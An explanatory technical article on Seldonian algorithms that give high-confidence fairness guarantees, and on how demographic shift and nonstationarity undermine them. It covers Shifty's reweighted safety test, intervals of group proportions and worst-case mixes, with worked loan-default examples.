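# High-confidence constraint guarantees under demographic shift and nonstationarity

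## What the guarantee promises and how a changed population breaks it

A machine-learning algorithm takes data and returns a model, such as a classifier that predicts which loan applicants will default. Most algorithms search for the model that scores best on one measure, such as accuracy. With a high-confidence constraint guarantee, the user also sets a limit on some behaviour of the model, such as the rate at which it wrongly flags women as likely defaulters. The algorithm may then return a model only if the data give strong statistical evidence that the model stays within that limit.

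That evidence comes from one population at one time, but the lender will use the model on other people, such as applicants from a newly opened branch or next year's applicants. The mix of groups may differ (demographic shift), or conditions may keep changing from one period to the next (nonstationarity). Either change can cause a model that passed its test to break the limit.

### The guarantee and the safety test

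Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, gave such guarantees a general form. Write D for the data, a for the algorithm and a(D) for the model that the algorithm returns. The user supplies a function g, which measures the unwanted behaviour of a model θ and is positive when θ violates the constraint. The user also picks δ, the largest acceptable probability of getting a model that violates it. The algorithm must then satisfy

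Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

An algorithm that meets this requirement is called Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The algorithm's designer is responsible for ensuring that it does. The user has to define bad behaviour but doesn't need to know which models behave badly.

In one application, the team predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. The constraint limited the gap between the average prediction errors for men and for women to 0.05 grade points. Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) tended to overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's. The Seldonian versions kept the gap within the limit with about 95% probability.

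The algorithm provides this guarantee by splitting the data. In the simplest regression version, it uses 20% of the data to choose a candidate model that should predict well and looks likely to pass a safety test. The safety test uses the other 80% to compute a high-confidence upper bound on g for that candidate. If the bound is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found" (NSF). The split is essential because a search through many models will often find one that looks safe on the searched data only by chance, and detecting this requires fresh data.

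Hoeffding's inequality is one way to get the bound. Given m independent observations in a range of width b, the true mean is at most the sample mean plus b√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the lender's classifier must have a false-positive rate of at most 0.20 for women, where a false positive is a woman whom the model flags although she would repay. Then g(θ) is that rate minus 0.20. Let δ be 0.05, and let the held-out data contain 1,000 women who repaid, of whom the candidate flags 160. The margin is 0.039, so the upper bound on the rate is 0.199 and the candidate just passes. With 500 women and the same observed rate of 0.16, the model is no worse, but there is less evidence for it. The margin grows to 0.055, so the bound is 0.215 and the algorithm returns NSF.

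Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution within the stated range, but its margin is wide. Student's t-test usually gives a tighter bound from the same data, but it assumes normality, which real data meet only approximately. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use such approximate tests quasi-Seldonian.

NSF counts as satisfying every constraint by definition. This is reasonable when the lender can keep using its existing way of making decisions, but much less reasonable when there is nothing to fall back on. An algorithm that always returns NSF is also Seldonian, even though it is useless. Judging an algorithm therefore requires knowing both how often it returns a model and how often it returns one that violates a constraint.

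### What the probability ranges over

Only the dataset D is random in the formula. If someone drew many datasets from the same population and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 100δ% of the runs would return a model that violates the constraint. The guarantee does not mean that a particular model is fair with 95% probability, because any given model either violates the constraint or does not.

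Runs that end in NSF count as successes, so the violation rate among returned models can be much higher than δ. If δ is 0.05 and the algorithm returns a model in only a tenth of its runs, half of the returned models could violate the constraint without breaching the guarantee. The risk also grows with repeated use, and over k runs the chance of at least one bad model can be as high as kδ, capped at 1. For a lender who retrains every month at δ = 0.05, the guarantee limits that chance only to 0.60 over a year.

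Conformal risk control, a family of methods, gives a different kind of guarantee. It limits the expected loss on the next case, averaged over draws of the data, but does not separately cap how often an unlucky draw leads to a bad model. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends these methods to the choice of policies.

The Seldonian formula depends on the population in two ways. The population determines which datasets are likely, and g is itself defined over that population. A false-positive rate, for example, is an average over the women who would repay in the population that supplied D. The rate for a different population is a different quantity, which the inequality does not bound. Thomas and colleagues listed as an open question whether bounds that tolerate some change in the data could provide guarantees when future data differ slightly from the training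 data.

### Two regions

A small example shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose the lender's applicants come from two regions. Among women who would repay, the classifier flags 10% in region 1 and 30% in region 2. Suppose also that the same proportion of female applicants would repay in both regions. Each region's share of all female applicants is then also its share of the women used to calculate the false-positive rate.

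In the training population, 70% of the women live in region 1 and 30% in region 2. The false-positive rate for women is

0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.16,

which is below 0.20. Later the mix becomes 40% and 60%, perhaps because the lender has opened branches in region 2. The rate is now

0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.22,

and the model violates the constraint. Nobody's treatment has changed. A woman in region 2 faced a 30% chance of a wrongful flag before the shift and faces the same chance after it. There are simply more women like her in the average.

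If p is the share of women who live in region 2, the rate is 0.10 + 0.20p, so the constraint holds up to p = 0.5 and fails beyond that. A shift toward region 1 would not break the constraint, since with 90% of women in region 1 and 10% in region 2, the rate falls to 0.12.

More data from the old population would not help. With 10,000 women in the safety test instead of 1,000, the margin shrinks to 0.012 and this candidate passes on almost every draw. The lender would be almost certain, correctly, that the model satisfies the constraint in the 70/30 population. But the same model violates it in the 40/60 population, so the probability of ending up with a bad model is close to 1, even though the user asked for at most 0.05.

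The constraint protects women, so the fairness attribute S is sex, but the proportions that changed are those of region, the demographic attribute T. If only the proportion of women among all applicants had changed, the false-positive rate for women would have stayed at 0.16, because it is calculated from women alone. The rate changed because the regional make-up of the women changed, and region is not part of the constraint. A lender who monitored only the balance of men and women would have missed this shift.

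*Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) gives a hospital example of the same arithmetic, under the name "subpopulation shift". A minority group makes up 10% of the training data, which come from academic medical centres, but 30% of the population in the region where doctors will use the model. The model's error in that region is a weighted average of the two groups' errors, which stay fixed while the weights change.

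### Kinds of change

The two-region case is the simplest kind of change because everything within each region stays the same. Other kinds alter other parts of the distribution. The definitions below largely follow *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022). "Features" are the facts the model uses, and the "label" is the true outcome it tries to predict.

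| Kind of change | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic shift | The proportions of the groups in T | Everything else within each group | More applicants come from region 2 |
| Covariate shift | The distribution of the features | The chance of each label, given the features and the group | An economic trend changes applicants' incomes |
| Label shift | How common each label is | The features of people with the same label and group | A disease is more common in one area than in another |
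| Concept shift | How the label depends on the features | Often the distribution of the features | Patients' natural resistance changes, so the same signs precede a different course of illness |

The first row is stricter than the survey's definition, which requires only that the proportions change. The two-region calculation depends on the added condition that nothing changes within the groups. If the women of region 2 had also become poorer, the figure of 0.30 might no longer hold, which would make the sum wrong.

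Barrainkua and colleagues say that most shifts in practice combine more than one of these types. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), another survey, adds a further type, dependence shift, in which the link between the label and the sensitive attribute changes. How a shift is classified also depends on what the lender records. If the data don't include region, the move from 70/30 to 40/60 can look like a change in the features, or in how repayment depends on them.

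Whether a guarantee survives a shift depends on both the constraint and the kind of shift. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies a form of label shift in which the label's frequency changes by different amounts in different groups. Among people with the same label and group, the distribution of features stays the same. A fixed classifier therefore keeps its true-positive and false-positive rates within each group. If it satisfied equalized odds, the requirement that these rates be equal across groups, before the shift, it still satisfies it exactly afterward.

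Demographic parity requires that the same share of each group receive a positive prediction. That share depends on what fraction of the group is actually positive, so a change in that fraction can break parity. Suppose a classifier gives a positive prediction to 80% of a group's actual positives and 10% of its actual negatives. If actual positives rise from 20% to 40% of the group, the share with a positive prediction rises from 24% to 38%. If the other group doesn't change, a classifier that began with perfect parity now has a gap of 14 percentage points. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier that does better than chance in both groups can satisfy parity before and after such a change only if the ratio between the two groups' changes has one exact value.

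A limit on an error rate can fail when the population changes, as it does in the two-region example. The invariance result requires the women who would repay to have the same distribution of features before and after the shift, and a new regional mix changes that distribution. The result still holds within each region, but that doesn't guarantee a constraint that averages over both.

When the distribution keeps drifting, there may be no settled new population to test against, so the user has to forecast. Sometimes the decisions themselves cause the change. Applicants who learn what the lender rewards may alter their applications or stop applying, and a loan can change a borrower's finances years later, an effect that a test of predictions at the time of the decision cannot detect.

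Part of this last problem is easier because whoever replaces one decision policy with another can often compute exactly how much more or less likely each action becomes. Prinster and colleagues base their method on this calculation and state that the environment must otherwise be stationary. If people respond to the new policy by behaving differently, the calculation captures only part of the change.

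### Importance weighting

Data from the old population can still give an estimate for a new one if the user knows how the two differ. Let p be the distribution that produced an observation Z, let q be the target distribution, and let h(Z) be the quantity to average, such as an error. Then

E_q[h(Z)] = E_p[(q(Z)/p(Z)) · h(Z)].

The ratio q(Z)/p(Z) is the importance weight. It makes observations that are more common in the target population count for more, so each woman from region 2 would count double in the example above. The old data must include every kind of case that matters in the new population, because weighting can't make up for people missing from the data. Large weights also make the estimate noisy, since a few observations then largely determine it. The user must also know q, or at least its ratio to p. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) try to relax this last requirement in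 *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, deriving guarantees that hold across a range of group proportions without knowledge of the deployment distribution.

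## Known new group proportions: reweighting the safety test

Suppose the lender knows that 40% of next year's applicants will come from region 1 and 60% from region 2, but has data only from the old 70/30 population. *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduced a class of Seldonian algorithms called Shifty for this situation. Shifty needs to know only the group proportions of the new population, whereas several earlier methods for fairness under covariate shift need at least some data from it. The user supplies these proportions, and an extension accepts a range for each one. The safety test then runs on the old data, with each observation reweighted so that the upper bound applies to the new population.

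The classifier doesn't have to use region. The lender needs each person's region only in the old data, to look up that person's weight.

### What Shifty assumes

The basic method covers constraints of the form

g(θ) = E[H | ξ] − τ.

H is a number computed for each person, ξ is the event that the constraint covers that person, and τ is the limit. In the lender's case, H is 1 if the classifier flags the applicant and 0 otherwise, ξ is the event that the applicant is a woman who would repay, and τ is 0.20.

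A prime marks the same quantity in deployment, so T is an applicant's region in the old population and T′ is an applicant's region in the new one. X stands for the features and Y for the label. Giguere and colleagues define demographic shift by two conditions:

- Pr(T = t) ≠ Pr(T′ = t) for at least one value t.
- The joint distribution of X′, Y′ and S′ given T′ = t equals that of X, Y and S given T = t, for every t.

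The inequality means that a shift has happened. The proof doesn't use it, and without a shift every weight would be 1. The proof assumes the equality, which requires next year's applicants from region 2 to have the same distribution of features, repayment and sex as the region 2 applicants in the data. The lender can't check this until new data arrive.

The deployed value is g′(θ) = E[H′ | ξ′] − τ, and the goal is now

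Pr(g′(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

### Deriving the weight

The derivation starts by splitting the deployed average into groups:

E[H′ | ξ′] = Σₜ E[H′ | ξ′, T′ = t] · Pr(T′ = t | ξ′).

Because nothing changes within a group, E[H | ξ, T = t] can replace the first factor. This is a quantity in the old population. Now let the weight φ(t) be group t's share of the people in ξ after the shift, divided by its share before:

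φ(t) = Pr(T′ = t | ξ′) / Pr(T = t | ξ).

Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by the old share then gives

E[H′ | ξ′] = Σₜ φ(t) · Pr(T = t | ξ) · E[H | ξ, T = t] = E[φ(T)H | ξ].

Shifty relies on the theorem that the reweighted observation Ĥ = φ(T)H has the same mean in the old population as H has in the new one. The average of Ĥ over the old data is therefore an unbiased estimate of the rate after deployment.

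The numerator of φ still refers to people for whom the lender has no data. Bayes' theorem, together with the assumption of stable groups, turns it into

Pr(T′ = t | ξ′) = Pr(ξ | T = t) · Pr(T′ = t) / Σᵤ Pr(ξ | T = u) · Pr(T′ = u).

The user supplies Pr(T′ = t), and everything else on the right describes the old population.

Applying Bayes' theorem to the denominator of φ as well gives a form that is easier to read:

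φ(t) = [Pr(T′ = t) / Pr(T = t)] × [Pr(ξ) / Pr(ξ′)].

The weight is the group's new share of all applicants divided by its old share, times a constant that is the same for every group. The constant adjusts for ξ becoming rarer or more common overall, and omitting it can seriously bias the estimate. Suppose women who would repay make up half of the applicants in region 1 but only a quarter in region 2. As applicants shift toward region 2, the share of all applicants in ξ falls from 0.425 to 0.35, so the constant is 0.425/0.35 = 1.21 and the correct weights are 0.69 and 2.43. With the classifier that flags 10% of these women in region 1 and 30% in region 2, the deployed false-positive rate is 0.186. A lender who used the plain ratios of 0.571 and 2.0 would underestimate it as 0.153.

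### The test on two regions

In the simpler version of the example, women who would repay are the same fraction of applicants in both regions, say one third. The constant is then 1, and the weights are

φ(region 1) = 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.571 and φ(region 2) = 0.6 / 0.3 = 2.0.

Let the held-out data contain 1,000 women who repaid, 700 from region 1 and 300 from region 2. The candidate flags 70 of the former and 90 of the latter. Their unweighted average is 0.16. The weighted mean is

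(70 × 0.571 + 90 × 2.0) / 1,000 = 0.22,

which is the rate in the new population.

To turn this estimate into a safety test, Giguere and colleagues apply the bound from Student's t-test to the weighted observations. If N held-out people fall under ξ and σ̂ is the sample standard deviation of their Ĥ values, the upper bound is

Û = (mean of Ĥ) + t₁₋δ,N₋₁ · σ̂ / √N,

where t₁₋δ,N₋₁ is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. The algorithm returns the candidate if Û − τ ≤ 0 and returns NSF otherwise.

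With δ = 0.05, the quantile is 1.646. For the candidate above, σ̂ is 0.579, so the margin is 0.030 and the bound is 0.250, and so the algorithm returns NSF. The table compares this candidate with two others that flag fewer women in region 2, assuming that the held-out rates match the true ones.

| Flagged in regions 1 and 2 | Rate in old mix | Rate in new mix | Unweighted bound | Weighted bound | Output of the weighted test |
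|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 0.160 | 0.220 | 0.179 | 0.250 | NSF |
| 10% and 23% | 0.139 | 0.178 | 0.157 | 0.205 | NSF |
| 10% and 18% | 0.124 | 0.148 | 0.141 | 0.172 | Model returned |

All three models would pass the unweighted test, including the one that violates the constraint in the new population. The weighted test rejects that model, but it also rejects the one in the middle row, whose deployed rate of 0.178 is acceptable.

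For a constraint on a difference or ratio of rates, Shifty divides δ among the rates, computes a reweighted confidence interval for each, and uses interval arithmetic to find the largest value of g that the intervals allow. Metevier, Giguere and colleagues developed this technique in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019). The resulting bounds are valid but can be wider than necessary because the technique ignores any dependence between the rates.

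### The price of the weights

The middle candidate would have passed on 1,000 fresh observations from the new population, with a bound of 0.198. Reweighted old data are less informative than that. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight of observation i. If all the weights are equal, n_eff is simply the number of observations. In the example the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 700 × 0.327 + 300 × 4 = 1,429. The effective sample size is therefore 700, or 70% of the original.

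This figure is only a rule of thumb, because it assumes that H varies equally in the heavily and lightly weighted groups. Here the classifier flags more of the heavily weighted women, which increases the spread of Ĥ. For the 10%/30% candidate, the margin of 0.030 is what the lender would get from slightly more than 500 fresh observations.

Larger shifts reduce the effective sample size far more. In one experiment on the Brazilian student records, Giguere and colleagues raised one racial group from 0.6% of the students to 30%. For a constraint that covers all students, each member of that group gets a weight of 50, and the effective sample size falls to about 6% of the original.

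The same sum of squared weights governs how well an algorithm can learn from reweighted data. For subpopulation shift, Asiaee and Aryan bound the extra error from limited data by a multiple of λ²/n₁ + (1 − λ)²/n₀, where λ is the weight on a group with n₁ observations and n₀ is the size of the other group. With λ = 0.6 and groups of 300 and 700, the sum is 1/700. They conclude that full reweighting is usually not the best way to train on a finite sample, because a mix between the old and new proportions introduces some bias but reduces the noise by more.

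That advice can help in choosing a candidate, because a poor choice still has to pass the safety test. Shifty selects the candidate by minimising the weighted classification error plus a penalty for a predicted failure of the test. The guarantee doesn't depend on this step, so the user can replace it with any other training method. The safety test, however, must use the new group proportions. If the lender tested the 10%/30% candidate on a compromise mix of 55% and 45%, the estimated rate would be 0.19, below the limit, although the deployed rate is 0.22.

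### When the weights are all 1

Suppose now that the changing attribute is the protected one, so that T and S are both sex, and that the constraint limits the gap between the false-positive rates of women and men. For the women's rate, ξ is the event that the applicant is a woman who would repay. Everyone in that event is a woman, before and after the shift, so

φ(woman) = Pr(T′ = woman | ξ′) / Pr(T = woman | ξ) = 1 / 1 = 1.

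The same calculation gives a weight of 1 for the men's rate, so neither rate changes, and the gap between them stays the same whatever the new proportions of women and men. This result applies to any constraint that compares rates within the groups of S, including demographic parity and equalized odds. It extends further for equalized odds, since Asiaee and Aryan point out that their invariance result for group-specific label shift still holds if group sizes change at the same time.

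For these constraints, an ordinary Seldonian test already provides everything that Shifty would. In general, the constraint value changes by

g′(θ) − g(θ) = Σₜ [Pr(T′ = t | ξ′) − Pr(T = t | ξ)] · E[H | ξ, T = t].

This is zero if the mix of T among the people in ξ stays the same, or if the average of H is the same for every value of T. Reweighting matters when neither is true, as in the lender's original problem.

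Reweighting can also matter when T equals S if the constraint pools the groups. Suppose a classifier makes errors on 5% of men and 15% of women, and the lender wants an overall error rate of at most 10%. If women rise from 30% to 60% of applicants, the overall rate goes from 8% to 11%, which exceeds the limit. In their experiments, Giguere and colleagues enforce constraints that compare groups of S, so T and S are different attributes in both datasets.

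### Missing groups and rare events

As printed, the theorem requires Pr(T = t) ≥ 0 for every t, which is true of any probability. The condition must be Pr(T = t) > 0, because otherwise the weight involves division by zero. Giguere and colleagues use the correct version in an appendix, where they describe how they simulate shifts. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023) gives the corresponding condition for labels, that any label that can occur in the target population must have a positive probability in the source population.

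A group with positive probability can still be missing from the held-out data. The smallest racial group in the Brazilian records makes up 0.2% of the students, so a random sample of 1,000 would include none of its members about 13.5% of the time. The weighted mean then leaves out that group's contribution, so the estimated rate of bad outcomes is likely to be too low.

*Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharyya and Barber, 2024) treats missing groups more cautiously. It studies prediction intervals under the same kind of shift and gives an unobserved group an infinite error score, which widens the intervals. The lender could similarly assume that the classifier flags everyone in a missing group.

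The t bound is also less reliable for small groups because it assumes normality. In the lender's example, Ĥ takes only the values 0, 0.571 and 2.0, so it can't be normal. The bound is approximate for every constraint on an error rate, but it becomes more accurate with more data because the sample mean gets closer to normal. Giguere and colleagues warn that the stated confidence may not hold on very small datasets and recommend other confidence intervals for them.

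Even a dataset that seems large can contain too few members of a growing group for a reliable safety test. Suppose a group grows from 0.6% to 30% of the people a constraint covers, and the classifier wrongly flags 30% of its members and 10% of everyone else. The deployed rate is then 0.16. A safety test on 1,000 people will include about six members of the group, of whom the classifier should flag about two. However, the sample has roughly a one in six chance of containing no flagged members of the group. In that case, the weighted mean is about 0.07, and σ̂ is also small because every observation with a weight of 50 is zero. The resulting bound is about 0.08, half the true rate. Such samples alone make the bound too low more than three times as often as δ = 0.05 allows.

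### Estimated weights

The proof also treats Pr(ξ | T = t) and Pr(T = t | ξ) as known numbers. Giguere and colleagues have the user compute them from the training data, but a finite sample gives only estimates, and the t bound does not account for errors in them.

Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, show that using estimated weights in place of the true ones can break a coverage guarantee under label shift. They built sets of labels that should contain the true label 90% of the time. With only 100 observations from each population, the sets built with estimated weights fell well short of 90% coverage, even though the weight estimates were unbiased. Sets built with the true weights contained the true label about 90% of the time.

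For Shifty, errors in Pr(T = t | ξ) turn out to be mostly harmless. If the lender estimates this probability by the region's share of the held-out women who repaid, the weighted mean simplifies to

0.4 × (70/700) + 0.6 × (90/300) = 0.22.

This is the average of the regions' flag rates, weighted by the new proportions. The old proportions no longer appear, so it doesn't matter whether the sample contained slightly too many women from one region.

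Bhattacharyya and Barber reach a similar conclusion for their prediction intervals. Earlier general results allowed for a coverage loss of order √(K/n) when the shares of K equally common groups are estimated from n observations. Bhattacharyya and Barber prove that the loss is at most the largest value of qₖ/nₖ, where qₖ is group k's share of the target population and nₖ is the number of observations from that group. With the lender's numbers, this is 0.6/300, or 0.2 percentage points. But their guarantee, like that of conformal risk control, holds only on average over draws of the data.

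Errors in Pr(ξ | T = t) are harder to dismiss, because this probability helps determine the new mix among the women who would repay. Suppose the lender estimates it from 3,000 held-out applicants, including 1,000 women who would repay. The estimate of region 2's share of this group in deployment then has a standard error of about 0.014. This adds uncertainty of only about 0.003 to the estimated false-positive rate, compared with the standard error of 0.018 that the t-test already includes.

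The problem is small here, but more data will not remove it, because both kinds of uncertainty shrink at the same rate. If the classifier instead flagged 35% of the women in region 1 and 10% in region 2, the probability that the bound is too low would be about 5.6% rather than 5%, even with a very large sample.

Work on prediction sets already provides the components of a fully rigorous test. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) replaces the known weights with a set of possible weights that contains the true ones with probability at least 1 − δ_w. For label shift, Si and colleagues construct such a set by placing an exact binomial confidence interval around each estimated probability, adding up the intervals' error probabilities, and carrying the intervals through the equations that determine the weights. Li and colleagues treat the same intervals as linear constraints on the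 weights and prove that the resulting ranges are never wider than Si and colleagues'.

For Shifty, the user would divide δ between intervals for Pr(ξ | T = t) and the safety test. The test would use the largest upper bound that any weights within those intervals can produce, with an inequality that doesn't assume normality in place of the t bound. Suppose the lender uses 0.01 of δ for the intervals. Region 2's share of the women who would repay could then be as high as 0.65 instead of 0.60, which raises the estimated rate for the original candidate from 0.22 to 0.23. A version of Hoeffding's inequality for weighted averages, with the remaining 0.04, adds a margin of 0.05, so the final bound is 0.28, compared with 0.25 from Shifty's t-test. The new bound is valid at any sample size, but only if the applicants within each region stay the same and the forecast of 40% and 60% is exactly right.

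## Bounded group proportions: testing the worst allowed mix

The lender may not know next year's exact regional mix, only that between 40% and 60% of applicants will come from region 2. Shifty also accepts intervals like this one. It tests the candidate at the mix, among all those the intervals allow, that gives the highest upper bound.

### The set Q and the test

A mix q = (q₁, …, q_K) lists the shares of the K groups in the deployment population. The user gives a lower limit aₜ and an upper limit bₜ for each group, and the allowed mixes form the set

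Q = {q : aₜ ≤ qₜ ≤ bₜ for every t, and Σₜ qₜ = 1}.

With two regions, an interval of 40% to 60% for region 2 implies the same interval for region 1. Q is then a line segment whose endpoints are the mixes 60/40 and 40/60.

Each mix has its own weights and therefore its own upper bound Û(q) on the deployed rate. Shifty returns the candidate only if

sup Û(q) ≤ τ, taken over all q in Q,

where "sup" (supremum) means the largest value, and τ is the limit, 0.20 in the lender's case.

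Suppose the true mix q* lies in Q and the candidate's deployed rate is above τ. Shifty can return this candidate only if Û(q) ≤ τ at every mix in Q, including q*. Û(q*) would then be below the true rate, which happens with probability at most δ by the guarantee for a known mix. The probability that Shifty returns a model that violates the constraint is therefore at most δ.

The same argument applies to every mix in Q, not just the true one. A model that violates the constraint at some mix in Q can pass the test only if it passes at that mix, which happens with probability at most δ.

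### Why testing many mixes needs no correction

The lender doesn't need to divide δ among the mixes in Q, even though there are usually infinitely many, because one candidate must pass at every mix. Adding mixes can only make it harder to pass. If the lender instead tested 20 models and used any that passed, each test would be another chance to accept a bad model, so the lender would have to divide δ among the tests.

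Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. A familiar example is the bioequivalence study, in which a manufacturer must show that a generic drug is neither much weaker nor much stronger than the original. The manufacturer tests each half of the claim at the 5% level, and the drug must pass both tests. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014), Berger says this framework makes it easy to construct tests with a chosen error rate. ASTM's *Controlling the Alpha Risk of Multiple Equivalence Tests* (2022) applies the principle to sets of equivalence tests.

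These tests can be stricter than necessary. Berger notes that the standard bioequivalence test has a maximum error probability of exactly 5%, but the actual probability can fall toward zero when the data are very noisy. Other tests with the same maximum are more powerful. Similarly, if the true mix is far from the worst one in Q, a bad model's chance of passing Shifty's test may be well below δ, but Shifty will also reject more good models.

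### How far region 2 can grow

If women who would repay are equally common among applicants in both regions, the original candidate, which flags 10% in region 1 and 30% in region 2, satisfies the constraint as long as region 2's share is at most 50%. The safety test adds a margin for sampling error, so it stops accepting the candidate at a smaller share. The table gives both limits for the three candidates from the previous section, again with 1,000 held-out women, δ = 0.05 and held-out rates that match the true ones.

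| Flagged in regions 1 and 2 | Largest share of region 2 that satisfies the constraint | Largest share that passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 50% | 39% |
| 10% and 23% | 76% | 57% |
| 10% and 18% | 100% | 83% |

With an interval of 40% to 60%, only the third candidate passes. The outcome is the same as when the lender knew that the share would be 60%, because 60% is the worst case for all three candidates. If the share turns out to be 40%, the second candidate's rate would be only 0.152, and a lender who had known the share could have used that model.

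If the lender knows nothing about the future mix, Q must include the case where everyone comes from region 2. The third candidate flags only 18% of women there, but the estimate then depends on just 300 women, so its upper bound is 0.219 and Shifty returns NSF.

Instead of choosing the upper end of the interval in advance, the lender can start at the old mix and raise region 2's share until the candidate fails. The resulting limit can be too high only if the candidate passes at the share where it starts to violate the constraint, which happens with probability at most δ. The last column of the table therefore needs no correction either.

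### Why a single rate peaks at a corner

Let rₜ be Pr(ξ | T = t), the fraction of group t that the constraint covers, and let hₜ be the average of H among those people. The deployed rate is

R(q) = Σₜ qₜrₜhₜ / Σₜ qₜrₜ,

a ratio of two linear functions of the mix. The denominator is positive, so for any number v, R(q) ≤ v exactly when

Σₜ qₜrₜ(hₜ − v) ≤ 0.

This expression is linear in q, and every mix in Q is a weighted average of Q's corners. So if the inequality holds at every corner, it holds throughout Q. Setting v to the highest rate at any corner shows that no mix in Q has a higher rate.

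At a corner of Q, every group except at most one has a share at an endpoint of its interval. For example, if three regions have intervals of 40–60%, 20–40% and 10–30%, Q is a hexagon, and one of its corners is the mix 40/40/20.

With the t bound on a single rate, the upper bound Û(q) still peaks at a corner, even though it contains a standard deviation and so is not a ratio of linear functions. Multiplying Û(q) ≤ v by the same denominator leaves a linear function plus a multiple of the standard deviation of terms that are linear in q. That standard deviation is convex, meaning its value at an average of two mixes is never more than the average of its values at those mixes. So if the inequality holds at all the corners, it holds everywhere in Q.

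The gap between two rates, however, can be largest at a mix inside the allowed range rather than at a corner. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the people who would repay in region 1 and 30% in region 2, regardless of sex. Women who would repay make up 20% of applicants in region 1 and 40% in region 2, while men who would repay make up 40% and 20%. If region 2's share of applicants can be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the gap between the women's and men's false-positive rates is 2.6 percentage points at both corners. At a share of 50%, the women's rate is 23.3% and the men's is 16.7%, a gap of 6.7 points. A lender with a 5-point limit who checked only the corners would miss this violation.

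### Searching Q numerically

Giguere and colleagues look for the largest bound with simplicial homology global optimisation, a general-purpose method from *A simplicial homology algorithm for Lipschitz optimisation* (Endres, Sandrock and Focke, 2018). The method searches for minima, so Shifty can apply it to the negative of the bound. It evaluates the function at points spread over the search space and joins neighbouring points into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. If the function is lower at one point than at all the points joined to it, a minimum may be nearby, so the method starts a local search there.

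Endres and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently smooth function, the area around each such point contains at least one place where the function is flat or has a minimum on the boundary. They also prove that the method won't start two searches for the same minimum, provided the points sample the function adequately. They say that for a black-box function there is no way to know whether the sampling is adequate without more information. In one of their examples, a function with three minima, both 15 and 150 sample points produced three starting points. A stable count is some evidence that the sampling is adequate, but every sample could have missed the same narrow peak.

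The documentation for shgo, the software version, describes convergence to a global minimum as "assured", but that is a claim about what happens as sampling continues, and a safety test has to stop at some point. The documentation also warns that the software is unlikely to solve black-box problems with more than 10 variables quickly. With two regions, the lender has only one share to vary and could simply check a fine grid, but treating the 50 US states as separate groups would leave 49 shares to vary.

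If the optimiser misses the maximum, the guarantee becomes weaker. The proof requires the value used in the test to be at least Û(q*), and a search that stops at a lower peak may return a smaller value. This error can cause Shifty to return a model that should have failed, but never to reject one that should have passed.

Evaluating the bound at many random mixes is a partial check on Shifty's optimiser. If any mix gives a higher bound than the optimiser found, the optimiser missed the maximum, but finding no such mix doesn't prove that it succeeded. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) randomly generates 30,000 shifted distributions for its experiments on certified fairness.

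### Bounding each group first

For a constraint on a single rate, the lender can avoid the search and also account for errors in the estimates of rₜ by combining the corner argument with separate bounds for each group. This method is not part of Shifty.

For every held-out applicant, let V be H − τ if the constraint covers that person and 0 otherwise. The mean of V in group t is

μₜ = rₜ(hₜ − τ).

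By the argument above with v = τ, the deployed model satisfies the constraint exactly when Σₜ qₜμₜ ≤ 0. The lender computes an upper bound Mₜ on each μₜ, allowing each bound an error probability of δ/K. With probability at least 1 − δ, all K bounds are correct, and then

Σₜ qₜμₜ ≤ Σₜ qₜMₜ for every mix q.

The right-hand side is linear in q, so its maximum over Q is at a corner. The algorithm returns the candidate if that maximum is at or below zero.

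The worst corner is easy to find, even with 50 groups. Each group starts at its lower limit. The remaining share goes first to the group with the highest Mₜ until that group reaches its upper limit, then to the group with the next highest, and so on until no share is left.

Suppose the lender has 3,000 held-out applicants, 2,100 from region 1 and 900 from region 2, and a third of each group are women who would repay. For the candidate that flags 10% and 18%, t bounds with an error probability of 0.025 each give M₁ = −0.026 and M₂ = 0.008. In the worst allowed mix, where 60% of applicants are from region 2, the weighted sum is about −0.006, so the algorithm returns the model.

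This method is more cautious than Shifty's test: the three candidates pass with region 2 shares of up to 33%, 49% and 76%, down from 39%, 57% and 83%. It becomes more cautious as the number of groups grows. With 50 groups, each bound has an error probability of 0.001, which raises the multiplier on its standard error from about 1.65 to at least 3.09. Small groups also have large standard errors.

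To bound a gap between two rates, the lender would need separate bounds for women and men in each region, and checking only the corners of Q would not be enough. It could instead divide Q into narrow slices and compute the largest possible gap in each. Because the group bounds hold simultaneously, the extra checks would not use more of δ.

### Choosing a candidate for the whole interval

When the user supplies intervals, Shifty's candidate selection must predict the result of the safety test from the highest bound over Q. The mix that produces that bound can differ between candidates.

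If the search considered only the 60% end of the lender's interval, it might favour a model that flags 30% of women in region 1 and 10% in region 2, since the model's overall rate at that end is 0.18. At the 40% end, the same model's rate is 0.22. Checking the whole interval favours models whose rates in the two regions are closer together, because their overall rate changes less with the mix.

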